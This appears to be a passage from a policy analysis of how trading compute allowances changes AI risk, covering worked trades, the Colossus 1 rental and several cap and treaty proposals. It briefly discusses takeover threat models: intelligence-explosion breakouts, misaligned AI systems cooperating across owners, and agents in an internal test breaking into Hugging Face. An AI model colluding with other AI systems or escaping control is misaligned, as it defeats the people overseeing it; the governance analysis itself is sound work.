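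- Copies in total. Risk rises with everyone's inference compute added together and divided by the compute that one copy needs.
- Copies under one controller. Risk rises with the same quotient for the largest holder only.
- Actors above a danger level. Risk rises with the number of holders that have enough compute to reach a dangerous capability.
- Breakout speed. Risk rises with the speed at which the best-equipped holder could run a software-driven intelligence explosion. With Davidson's factor of 5, from his Forethought post, speed grows as the 0.7th power of compute.

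Only the function based on the total number of copies depends on total compute alone, and only if all holders use their compute in the same way. The other five also depend on how compute is divided among holders. In the functions based on the largest holder, a sale to that holder raises the risk, a sale by it lowers the risk, and a sale between two small holders usually leaves the risk unchanged. In the function that counts actors above the danger level, a sale changes the risk only if it moves the buyer or the seller across that level.

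### Two worked trades

In the first trade, five holders have 20 units each, and four of them sell 10 units to the fifth, leaving one holder with 60 units and four with 10. In the second, ten holders have 10 units each, and five of them sell everything to the other five, who end up with 20 each. In the table, all holders use their compute in the same way, and the danger level is set at 15 units.

| Risk function | Five of 20 become 60, 10, 10, 10, 10 | Ten of 10 become five of 20 |
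|---|---|---|
| Largest run | 3 times larger | 2 times larger |
| Inference-boosted capability | up to 2.2 times higher | up to 1.6 times higher |
| Copies in total | no change | no change |
| Copies under one controller | 3 times as many | 2 times as many |
| Holders with at least 15 units | from 5 to 1 | from 0 to 5 |
| Breakout speed of the leader | 2.2 times faster | 1.6 times faster |

In the first trade, the buyer's largest run triples if the buyer keeps devoting the same share of its allowance to that run. Better training methods multiply effective compute about 2.5-fold a year, so the buyer gets a model about 14 months earlier than it otherwise would. The 2.2-fold increase in inference-boosted capability (3^0.7 ≈ 2.2) is a maximum, because it applies only if the buyer was short of chips for a single task. Few tasks need that many chips, so the real change is probably close to zero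 unless the buyer also trains a bigger model.

The total number of copies stays the same, but the buyer's share rises from a fifth to three-fifths, more than all its rivals have together. The buyer used to have as many copies as each rival and now has six times as many. For someone who worries about one company or ruler dominating the rest, this lead over rivals matters more than the tripling of the buyer's own copies.

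The trade cuts the number of holders above the danger level from five to one. If each such holder has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe falls from 4.9% to 1%, so a person who mainly fears diffusion should welcome the trade. But this result depends on the danger level. If it is 30 units, no holder is above it before the trade and one is afterwards. If it is 8 units, all five are above it before and after. The same trade can therefore lower the risk from diffusion, raise it or leave it unchanged, and nobody knows the true danger level.

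A breakout that would have taken the leader a year takes about five and a half months after the trade, or about seven months if speed grows with the square root of compute, as Kokotajlo guesses. The leader also becomes three and a half times as fast as each of the sellers. (Davidson's factor and Ord's rule both give 2.2 by coincidence, since the factor is about the speed of research and the rule is about performance on a task.) Davidson also points out that a pause is unstable if several projects could break out, because each is tempted to go first for fear of the others. If a breakout takes at least 15 units, only one project can do it after the trade. That removes the mutual fear, but it also leaves nobody who could keep up if that project went ahead.

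All of this assumes a breakout uses one company's chips. If a government could seize every chip in its country, the risk would depend on national totals. A sale between two American companies would not change the risk, but a sale from an American company to a Chinese one would change it a great deal.

The second trade is worse on five of the six measures and better on none. It increases both concentration and diffusion because it pools holdings that were too small to be dangerous. The chance of at least one catastrophe rises from zero to 4.9% on the same assumptions, and the largest holding doubles. The result for diffusion again depends on the danger level. At 8 units, the number of dangerous holders would fall from ten to five.

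Many people fear both concentration and diffusion, so they have to weigh one against the other. Suppose, using invented weights, that the yearly risk is one percentage point for each holder with at least 15 units, plus a tenth of a point for each unit of the largest holding. The first trade then leaves the risk at 7%, because the part from the number of holders falls from 5 points to 1 while the part from the largest holding rises from 2 points to 6. The second trade raises the risk from 1% to 7%.

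A regulator who stopped the trading partway could also leave the risk higher than it was at the start or would have been at the finish. When each seller in the first trade has sold 5 units, the buyer has 40, all five holders are still at or above 15, and the risk is 9%. If each seller sells one more unit, the risk falls to 5.4%, and then it climbs back to 7% as trading continues.

### Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1

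The clearest real transfer so far is Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by SpaceX, which acquired xAI in February 2026. On 6 May, Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* announced that the company would use all of the site's capacity, over 220,000 Nvidia chips. Epoch AI first estimated that capacity at about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Its *Colossus 1* page later gave 276,000, based on 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 newer B200s.

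Both companies were adding chips at the time, so the table isolates the transfer by applying the later figure to Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025.

| User | Before (H100e) | After (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,743,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 1,466,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 339,000 |
| All three | 3,548,000 | 3,548,000 |

Anthropic gains 23% and SpaceXAI loses 45%. OpenAI probably remains the largest user, though the estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic are uncertain enough that Anthropic could be larger. The transfer affects the six measures as follows.

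Colossus 1 is big enough for a record training run. If its chips spent three months on one run at 40% of peak, they would perform about 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than three times the estimate for Grok 4. But Anthropic already had a larger site, the data center Amazon runs for it in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Epoch AI estimates had about 690,000 H100e in March. Anthropic also said the new capacity would go to its subscribers. SpaceXAI kept most of the larger Colossus 2, and Musk said the company had already moved its training there, according to *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026). So the transfer probably didn't directly enlarge either company's biggest run.

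Colossus 1 may have indirectly given Anthropic more computing power for training. If it serves subscribers who would otherwise have used chips elsewhere, Anthropic can train models on those other chips. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, describes software that Anthropic built to spread its work across several makes of chip and several cloud companies, which makes such a switch easier. Nobody outside the company knows how much computing power it has moved to training this way.

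Anthropic could already put as many chips as it liked on a single task, so its own inference-boosted capability did not change, but the capability available to its customers did. On the day of the announcement, Anthropic doubled the five-hour usage limit for paying users of Claude Code, its coding agent. By Ord's rule, doubling the inference on a task raises capability about as much as multiplying the training compute by 1.6. That is also an upper limit on the customers' gain, since those who needed more inference could already pay for it by the token.

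The transfer's effect on the total number of copies depends on what the chips were doing before. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* describes a site that was a poor fit for training Grok and now runs inference for Claude. Under the earlier assumptions about how many tokens a chip generates, 276,000 H100e can run roughly 700,000 to 7 million copies. If the chips had been training models or standing idle, the transfer added about that many copies without any new chips. If they had been running Grok for its users, it mostly replaced one company's copies with another's. Willison notes that xAI gave notice the night before the deal that it would shut down several Grok models, and he wonders whether it had been running them on Colossus 1.

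OpenAI still controlled the largest stock of compute. Anthropic's stock rose from 68% to 84% of OpenAI's, a slight improvement for anyone who wants the leader to have strong rivals. The number of actors above a danger level changed only if that level lies between 339,000 and 615,000 H100e, in which case SpaceXAI fell below it, or between 1.19 million and 1.47 million, in which case Anthropic rose above it. SpaceXAI's remaining chips could still have repeated Grok 4's training in about a month. Using Davidson's factor, a breakout by Anthropic would be about 16% faster than before, and one by SpaceXAI about 34% slower.

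It isn't obvious who controls the rented chips. Anthropic decides which models run on them, but Musk wrote that SpaceX would "reserve the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. However, IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* reports that under the terms the companies filed with the US securities regulator, neither side can cancel before early 2027, and either can do so afterwards on 90 days' notice. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026), SpaceX told the regulator that it could easily pass the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models. The same chips could therefore move between holders several times in a few years, and analysts would have to work out the effect on each measure again after each move.

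The deal has also grown since June, when Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 chips, some of them in Colossus 2. By October, it was to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered everything, which Anthropic expects in December. At the same price for computing power, that would buy roughly 1.3 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* projects 1.8 million H100e at that site in early 2027, and Google is renting about 280,000 from SpaceX. Anthropic would then be using more of SpaceX's chips than SpaceX's own AI lab. It is unclear whether Anthropic would also pass OpenAI, because Epoch AI expects OpenAI's compute to more than triple during 2026.

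### Whether the aggregate view makes trading safe

Trading allowances is harmless if risk depends only on total compute, which requires a unit of compute to add the same risk whoever holds it. There are two reasons to doubt that it does.

One reason trading allowances can change the risk is that buyers may use compute differently from sellers. Some of the compute outside the five leading developers, such as the chips that rank social media posts, adds little to catastrophic risk. If governments had capped the world's compute at 16 million H100e and the leading developers had bought everyone else's allowances, the compute used for frontier AI would have grown 2.6-fold, from 6.1 million to 16 million H100e, with no change in the cap.

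Prices push toward that extreme case. A market moves allowances to whoever will pay the most, and at present that is often a frontier developer. Forlini reports that Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute, or about two dollars of revenue for each dollar of compute. Epoch AI attributed a rise of about 30% in chip rental prices in the first months of 2026 mainly to Anthropic and OpenAI. Under a tradable cap, their share would probably grow, and it would grow faster than if allowances stayed where governments had put them.

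Buyers may also be more careless than sellers. If a unit of compute adds 1 to the risk when a cautious company uses it and 3 when a reckless one does, a sale of 10 units from the first to the second raises the risk by 20. Reckless companies aren't necessarily rich, though, so it's hard to say whether the market would move allowances toward them or away from them. Trading is harmless between holders that use compute in the same way, such as two cloud companies that run the same open-weight model for similar customers.

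The other reason is that it may matter who controls the copies. Some harms need many copies working together, and a sale of allowances can put enough of them under one controller without changing total compute. The best defence of the aggregate view here is Karnofsky's argument that AI systems with goals unlike people's would cooperate whoever owned them. But a tradable cap that relied on this argument would be least safe if the AI systems were obedient, because their owners could then use them to gain power.

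### Whether the largest-run view makes trading dangerous

The opposite claim is that, if risk depends on the largest run, trading is dangerous because it lets one company collect enough compute for a bigger run than anyone could otherwise manage. This is true if the buyer puts the extra allowances into one run. The relevant quantity is s × x, and s can vary widely between companies.

Suppose the buyer in the first worked trade is a company that mostly serves customers and puts 10% of its allowance into its largest run, while each seller puts in 50%. The trade raises the buyer's largest run from 2 units to 6 and cuts each seller's from 10 to 5. The largest holding triples, but the largest run at any of these companies falls from 10 units to 6.

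Developers' past runs suggest that s is usually small. Epoch AI's estimates imply that xAI had around 400,000 H100e on average during 2025, so Grok 4's 246 million H100-hours were about 7% of a year's supply. Meta trained Llama 4 Behemoth, its largest disclosed run of 2025, on 32,000 H100s, but it owned over 700,000 H100e at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI's median estimate for its AI lab alone is 248,000. Something other than the company's total compute limited runs of this size, so buying allowances would not have removed that limit.

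Buying allowances also doesn't put the chips in one place. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble connecting Colossus 1 to two other campuses more than ten miles away, partly because of network delays, and that the site's mix of chip generations made things worse. This applies mainly to runs too big for the site, where xAI was running jobs on more than 150,000 chips according to a February 2025 statement in Epoch AI's record. Still, the connection trouble suggests that for very large runs the size and quality of a company's sites can matter more than the number of allowances it holds.

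One limit of this defence of trading is that a company's need for inference doesn't grow just because it buys allowances. If the buyer in the first trade needs 15 of its 20 units to serve customers, it has 5 left for other work. With 60 units it has 45 left, nine times as many, so its largest run could grow much faster than its holding.

Splitting the extra compute among several runs doesn't avoid the problem if each model learns from the one before, and spending it on experiments makes every later run more effective.

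The third reason is that a company can change how it uses its allowances. Anthropic seems to have rented Colossus 1 because it was short of capacity for its customers, and selling allowances to a company in that position does little to increase the largest run at first. If demand falls or another supplier steps in, the company can use the same allowances for training. If risk grows with the largest run, the danger therefore comes from the buyer's later choices, which an ordinary allowance doesn't restrict but a separate ceiling on single runs would.

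## Cap and allowance proposals tested against each view

Three published proposals would let companies trade rights to use or build computing power. One covers large training runs, another covers inference for customers, and the third covers the production of chips and robots. Two treaty drafts and an American rule on renting chips set limits but don't create tradable rights.

### Permits for high-stakes training runs

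The proposal closest to emissions trading is in Christoph's February 2026 article for the World Economic Forum, *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*. A regulator would use compute thresholds and other signs of capability to decide which training runs are high-stakes, then cap the total compute for those runs in a given period. Developers would need permits for the compute in each such run and could sell any they didn't use. Random audits and rising penalties would make complying cheaper than cheating.

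The number of permits a run needs would also depend on a risk multiplier, based partly on independent evaluations. If a developer with strong safeguards had a multiplier of 0.5 and a careless one had 2 (both figures are invented), then for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP the first would need permits for 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the second for 2 × 10²⁶. Similarly, banks must hold more capital against riskier assets.

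The multiplier solves one problem with ordinary allowances, which is that trading them can raise total risk. In an earlier example, a cautious company sold 10 units to a reckless one whose compute was three times as risky, and the risk rose by 20. With multipliers of 1 and 3, the buyer could use only 3.3 units with the same permits, and the risk would stay the same. A sale never changes the total of compute times multiplier, so trading doesn't change risk if risk depends only on that total. This condition requires accurate multipliers, and each extra FLOP at a given developer must add as much risk as the last one.

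On the largest-run view, an extra FLOP adds more risk in a record run than in a small one, and the multiplier doesn't stop one developer from buying enough permits for a very large run. Suppose the cap is 10²⁸ FLOP a year, enough for twenty runs the size of Grok 4's. A developer with a multiplier of 1 could buy every permit and train a single model with 10²⁸ FLOP, which would have taken about three months on the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025. A developer with a multiplier of 0.5 could train one with 2 × 10²⁸. The developers with the best safeguards would therefore have the loosest limit on the size of their runs. This may be reasonable if their safeguards also work on much bigger models, but evaluators would have to judge that from the developers' earlier, weaker models.

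Rival bids for permits would make a huge run expensive. But Christoph expects the market to move permits to the highest-value uses, and if the biggest model earns the most, its developer can outbid the others.

A regulator could instead make the multiplier rise with the size of the run. If the multiplier were the run's size divided by 10²⁶ FLOP, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have a multiplier of 10 and use up the whole cap, so nobody could train anything larger. But ten runs of 10²⁶ FLOP would need only a tenth as many permits as that one run, which would give developers a strong reason to train a chain of smaller models that learn from each other. Christoph lists splitting work to stay below thresholds as an unsolved design problem. To prevent such splitting, the regulator would have to count the compute used across a model's whole ancestry.

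Christoph uses the largest-run view to decide which runs need permits and a form of the aggregate view to limit them, because the cap applies to their sum. If another view is right, the permits miss much of the risk:

- Inference can make a small model perform like a larger one, and it needs no permits.
- Once a developer has paid for the permits to train a model, it can run as many copies as its chips allow.
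- A follower that reaches a dangerous capability with a run below the threshold never enters the market.
- Companies can keep adding chips, so if the system collapsed, they would have a larger stock to train on.

Christoph would auction permits and spend some of the money on auditing and evaluation in countries that lack them. This could help with the third problem if it lets more governments spot dangerous models from smaller developers. He concedes that compute isn't the same as harm and that permits would be one of several safeguards.

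The history of carbon markets is less encouraging than Christoph suggests. When the European Union started its scheme in 2005, it issued too many permits and prices crashed. It later tightened the cap, and the emissions covered by the scheme have now fallen by roughly 47%. Christoph concludes that imperfect pricing beats no pricing. That is plausible for carbon, because a few years of loose caps add some tonnes to a total that regulators can still bring down. But if a compute cap is too loose for one year, somebody could train an uncontrollable model, and tightening the cap the next year wouldn't help.

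### Allowances for inference only

In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose a yearly limit on the power that companies use for consumer inference. They would not limit training, because they think a limit on all the compute used in AI development would be harsh, unrealistic and bad for research. Only companies above a certain number of FLOP would have to take part. These companies would receive allowances free, because charging for them might drive companies to other countries, and they could sell unused allowances or save them for later years.

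Two formulas determine what each company i gets:

A_i = O_i × B × C_i

F_i = A_i / E_i

A_i is the company's allowance. O_i is its output, which Bornstein and Bedi would measure as the FLOP it uses. B is a benchmark for watts per FLOP, and E_i is the company's actual watts per FLOP. C_i is an assistance factor, which could be 1 for everyone, or lower for a company that broke the rules or abused a monopoly. F_i is the number of FLOP the company can perform with its allowance.

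Take two invented companies with an assistance factor of 1:

- A large one uses 10²⁷ FLOP a year and exactly meets the benchmark. Its allowance covers 10²⁷ FLOP.
- A small one uses 10²⁶ FLOP a year and needs half the benchmark's power. Its allowance covers 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so it can sell half.
- If the large company buys that half, it can perform only 5 × 10²⁵ more FLOP, because its chips use twice as much power.

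The seller gives up room for 10²⁶ FLOP, and the buyer gains room for half as much. A sale in the opposite direction would double the compute those allowances permit. Because these trades change total compute, they aren't necessarily harmless even if risk depends only on that total.

The total isn't fixed in advance either, since allowances depend on what companies already use. Bornstein and Bedi mention the EU's emissions scheme, which adjusts free permits using a two-year rolling average of output. If a company's inference tripled every year, its average for the previous two years would be about 22% of its current use. The allowances would then restrict growth severely, but the limit would depend on past use rather than on how much inference is safe.

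They also prove, in a simple model, that companies would use less compute under their system. A company in the model weighs better performance, which improves with the number of FLOP at a rate set by a constant k, against a cost a for each FLOP. Without allowances, its best choice is (k/a)^(1/(k+1)) FLOP. If allowances trade at a price b per FLOP, the best choice falls to (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)). When k is 1 and b equals a, the company uses 29% less compute. The number of allowances it receives doesn't affect this result, and a tax of b per FLOP would have the same effect. The model leaves out how the allowance price would depend on the number the government issued.

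Bornstein and Bedi aim to cut energy use and emissions and to help academics and small companies compete, not to reduce catastrophic risk. But they worry that only a few companies could build AI that matches people at most tasks, and that nobody could stop those companies from misusing it. They hope more competition would help. Their concern is similar to that of people who fear concentration, though their system limits the leading companies in only one kind of work.

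If the largest run determines the risk, the allowance system offers no protection and might add to the risk, because a company short of inference allowances could move its chips to training. If the risk comes from many copies, the allowances would slow the growth in customers' copies, but a company's own copies would apparently be exempt, since the limit covers consumer use. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were part of an internal test. Saved allowances also allow sudden jumps, because a company that saved a fifth of its allowance each year for five years could use twice its annual allowance in the sixth.

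The system would pay small developers to stay in business, a concern for anyone who fears diffusion. Its effect on automated research could be even worse. Inference allowances would make serving customers more expensive and leave research unrestricted, whereas the Institute for Progress suggests rewarding companies for moving chips from risky research to serving customers.

### Permits to build chips and robots

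Plan A, set out in the AI Futures Project's July 2026 scenario *AI 2040*, would limit production instead of use. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka quote the relevant passage in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026). Countries would confine AI-run industry to special economic zones, cap their total production of robots and compute, and sell permits "to the highest bidder". Companies could trade the permits freely, and the state would pay the revenue out to its citizens.

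In the scenario, production of robots and compute may grow fourfold a year. The US cap in 2032 is 80 million robots and 5 billion H100e, the latter more than 300 times the world's working stock at the end of 2025. At about $200,000 each, 80 million robot permits would raise $16 trillion, or about $47,000 per American, close to the scenario's $45,000 Citizen's Dividend for that year. Rodriguez and Cox describe the limit as one doubling a year, but they seem to mean the economy, which they say grows by about 85% in 2032–33, rather than chips.

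The permits are partly a way to share wealth after AI has replaced most workers. Growiec and colleagues calculate that they would work like a tax on chips and robots, with the proceeds going to everyone, but would be harder to evade than a tax because companies must pay before they build. They also point out that a small group of owners would still own the machines. The dividend would therefore not protect against the danger some people fear, that whoever commands the most AI copies could dominate everyone else, since it gives people income but no control over the chips.

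The safety of the plan depends mostly on how governments monitor the chips. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* lists the rules:

- Factories, buyers and data centers register with the government and submit to inspections, and buyers need permission to resell chips.
- Data centers must be very secure against cyberattacks.

- Data centers that train AI publish basic facts such as the size of their training runs, and must be able to prove which code they are running.

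All companies would also train under the same compute ceiling. This ceiling, rather than the production permits, would stop a buyer from assembling a record run. Christoph's proposal differs from Plan A in that only the cap on total compute limits a single run. If Plan A's ceiling held, a company that bought many permits could run more copies and serve more customers, but it couldn't train a model above the ceiling.

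The plan projects that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least 25% as much compute as the leader. If the ten include the leader, it would hold at most 31% of their combined compute. Freely traded permits wouldn't guarantee this result, since the richest company could keep buying them. A rental like that of Colossus 1 would also change who uses the chips without any transfer of permits.

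Under Plan A, 5 billion H100e running only inference could support between 12 and 120 billion copies of present-day models, on the earlier assumptions about how many tokens a chip generates. Spreading them among ten companies helps if the danger is one company with an overwhelming lead, but much less if Karnofsky is right that what matters is how AI systems compare with humans in number and resources.

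The plan combines two opposite policies on diffusion. Companies would publish their algorithms, so any company with enough chips could build a comparable model, but after 2030 nobody could train new open-weight models. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes two reasons for keeping weights closed besides the ease of removing safeguards: terrorists might use open-weight models to design biological weapons, and secret projects might use them to start an intelligence explosion. Astral Codex Ten raises the concern that a less idealistic government would ban open weights without forcing companies to share their algorithms, which would leave all the concentration in place. Even if governments did both, about ten companies would reach each new capability at roughly the same time.

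The same plan could extend permits to ordinary computers. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of today's phones and computers, linked together. Nobody could do this in secret now, but if an economic boom pushed production of these devices towards twice its present level, governments could cap production with tradable permits or require chips that can't train AI. Without a boom, consumer hardware would reach that level in the mid-2030s at its current rate of growth.

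If risk depends on the stock of chips that someone could turn to AI research, Plan A is the riskiest of the three trading proposals, because it deliberately enlarges that stock while holding capabilities back. Davidson makes this objection, and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, accepts part of it. According to *A short summary*, Larsen thinks building more data centers is a good idea only if fast growth brings big benefits (for example because secret projects are a serious threat), inspections are reliable, and the two countries can reliably destroy each other's chips if the deal collapses. These conditions are demanding, and Davidson doubts the last one most.

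### Treaties that limit single runs

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's 2023 draft treaty for a "global compute cap" would ban the development of any AI system that uses more than an agreed amount of computing power, but it would not limit the world's total. A hundred companies could each train a model just below the limit and together use almost a hundred times that amount. The draft leaves no allowances to trade, because compute below the limit isn't scarce and nobody may buy permission to exceed it.

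The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a stricter draft in November 2025. It would have the United States and China lead a coalition with these limits:

- No training run may exceed 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Further training of an existing model may not exceed 10²³ FLOP.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP may go ahead under monitoring.
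- Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s must be in a monitored facility.

The training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and one five-hundredth of the estimate for Grok 4. The cluster limit, though it looks extreme, fits the training limit well, because sixteen H100s at 40% of their peak would take about two and a half years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. A group would need far more chips to break the treaty quickly.

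Both drafts rest on the largest-run view and would work against a danger that appears only in very large runs. But a fixed limit on run size would become less effective as training methods improved. Kimi K2.5, trained with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, scored about as well as GPT-5. If methods improved 2.5-fold a year, a developer could get the same result from 10²⁴ FLOP in about two years. MIRI's draft addresses this by also banning research that would bring superintelligence closer, such as work on more efficient training. That ban would be much harder to verify than a limit on runs, because researchers can work on algorithms without a large cluster.

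MIRI's draft would let people keep using current AI applications, which makes it easier to accept but means that copies of today's models could keep multiplying. The 16 million H100e operating at the end of 2025 could run roughly 40 to 400 million copies if they did nothing else. If a few thousand cooperating copies of a current model are already enough for a serious attack, as the Hugging Face incident makes plausible, the treaty would stop that danger from growing through more capable models but not through more copies. Models with published weights would also remain available to anyone with enough chips, though monitoring would make large secret deployments harder.

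The drafts and Plan A also differ in how long they would need to last. Plan A calls a nearly complete halt Plan S, and prefers it if a deal between the United States and China would be stable and if training more capable AI early on would do little for safety. Plan A doubts that such a deal would be stable and says even a well-implemented Plan S might collapse within about a decade. The START treaties on nuclear weapons fell apart after about thirty years. According to Plan A, the best versions of Plan S would stop the growth of capabilities, give the world several years to think, and then let growth resume. MIRI's draft has a similar purpose, since it would hold until developers could proceed without the dangers it describes.

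If such a treaty failed, the results would depend on what had happened to the chips. Limiting training runs but not chip production could leave the same problem as Plan A, with customers paying for a growing stock of chips. With MIRI's monitoring, governments would at least know where most of the chips were.

### An American limit per customer

The United States set a different kind of limit in its November 2026 export control rule on renting compute to Chinese companies, which caps each customer's capacity at about 760 H100s, whatever the customer uses it for. This number may not last long, because American chip rules change often. Bornstein and Bedi list new versions from 2022, 2023 and 2024, followed by a loosening in early 2026.

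The rule doesn't have to separate training from inference, which avoids one of the hardest problems in the other proposals. It limits how much computing power one controller can rent, so it fits the view that concentration matters, although its purpose is to restrain Chinese companies and it doesn't limit American ones. It doesn't cap total compute or create allowances that could be sold.

A customer with 760 H100s running at 40% of peak could perform about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. It would need at least 26 years to repeat Grok 4's training, so the rule would keep a company with no other chips from doing a record-size training run. But the same customer could repeat a run the size of Kimi K2.5's in under four months. If the dangerous capability needs only a run of that size, or if somebody has published the weights of a model that has it, the limit is too high to help.

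On the earlier assumptions, the same chips could run between about 1,800 and 18,000 copies, more than the 1,200 agents on the Hugging Face message board. A single customer could therefore run enough copies for a similar attack, but not the millions that might overwhelm a whole country.

Related companies could get around the limit by renting separately, so ten of them could rent 7,600 H100s in total. If they used several providers, they might struggle to train one model across the separate sites, but they could easily run copies in all of them. Enforcement depends on knowing who the customers are. Astral Codex Ten reports that in January 2026 the Trump administration required chipmakers to make bank-style identity checks on their customers and to prove that those customers check their own. Such checks could help uncover related companies, but they can't stop unrelated ones from each renting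 up to the limit, so the rule restricts the diffusion only of capabilities that need more than 760 chips.

### The proposals side by side

Governments could add a limit per customer and a limit per run to a market in allowances. Companies could trade under a cap on total compute, while a fixed ceiling applied to each run, including the compute used in the earlier runs it built on. Trading would then affect how many runs a company could do and how many copies it could deploy, but it couldn't raise the ceiling for anyone.

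The table shows how each proposal would work if a given view of risk were correct. It assumes that governments enforce the rules as written.

| Proposal | Largest run | Inference-boosted capability | Many copies | More actors | Stock of chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christoph: tradable permits for high-stakes training | Limits the total, but one buyer could use it all | No limit | No limit | Covers only runs above the threshold | No limit |
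| Bornstein and Bedi: tradable inference allowances | No limit, and chips may move to training | Makes heavy use by customers costlier | Slows customers' copies, not internal ones | Helps small developers stay in business | No limit |
| Plan A: tradable permits to build chips and robots | Common ceiling on training, separate from the permits | Ceiling on capabilities, if inspectors can enforce it | Slows growth but allows billions | About ten strong companies, no new open weights | Grows quickly, so safety depends on destroying it |
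| Miotti and Wasil: ban on systems above a compute line | Direct limit, weaker as methods improve | No limit below the line | No limit | Slows followers only if they copy the leaders | No limit |
| MIRI: ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP | Direct limit, plus limits on research | Current models can still use more inference | Current models can still multiply | Slows new capabilities, not existing ones | Monitored, but most chips remain |
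| US rule: about 760 H100s per Chinese customer | Stops record runs on rented chips | Limits the number of tasks more than ability | Thousands per customer | No limit on the number of customers | Only limits each customer's share |
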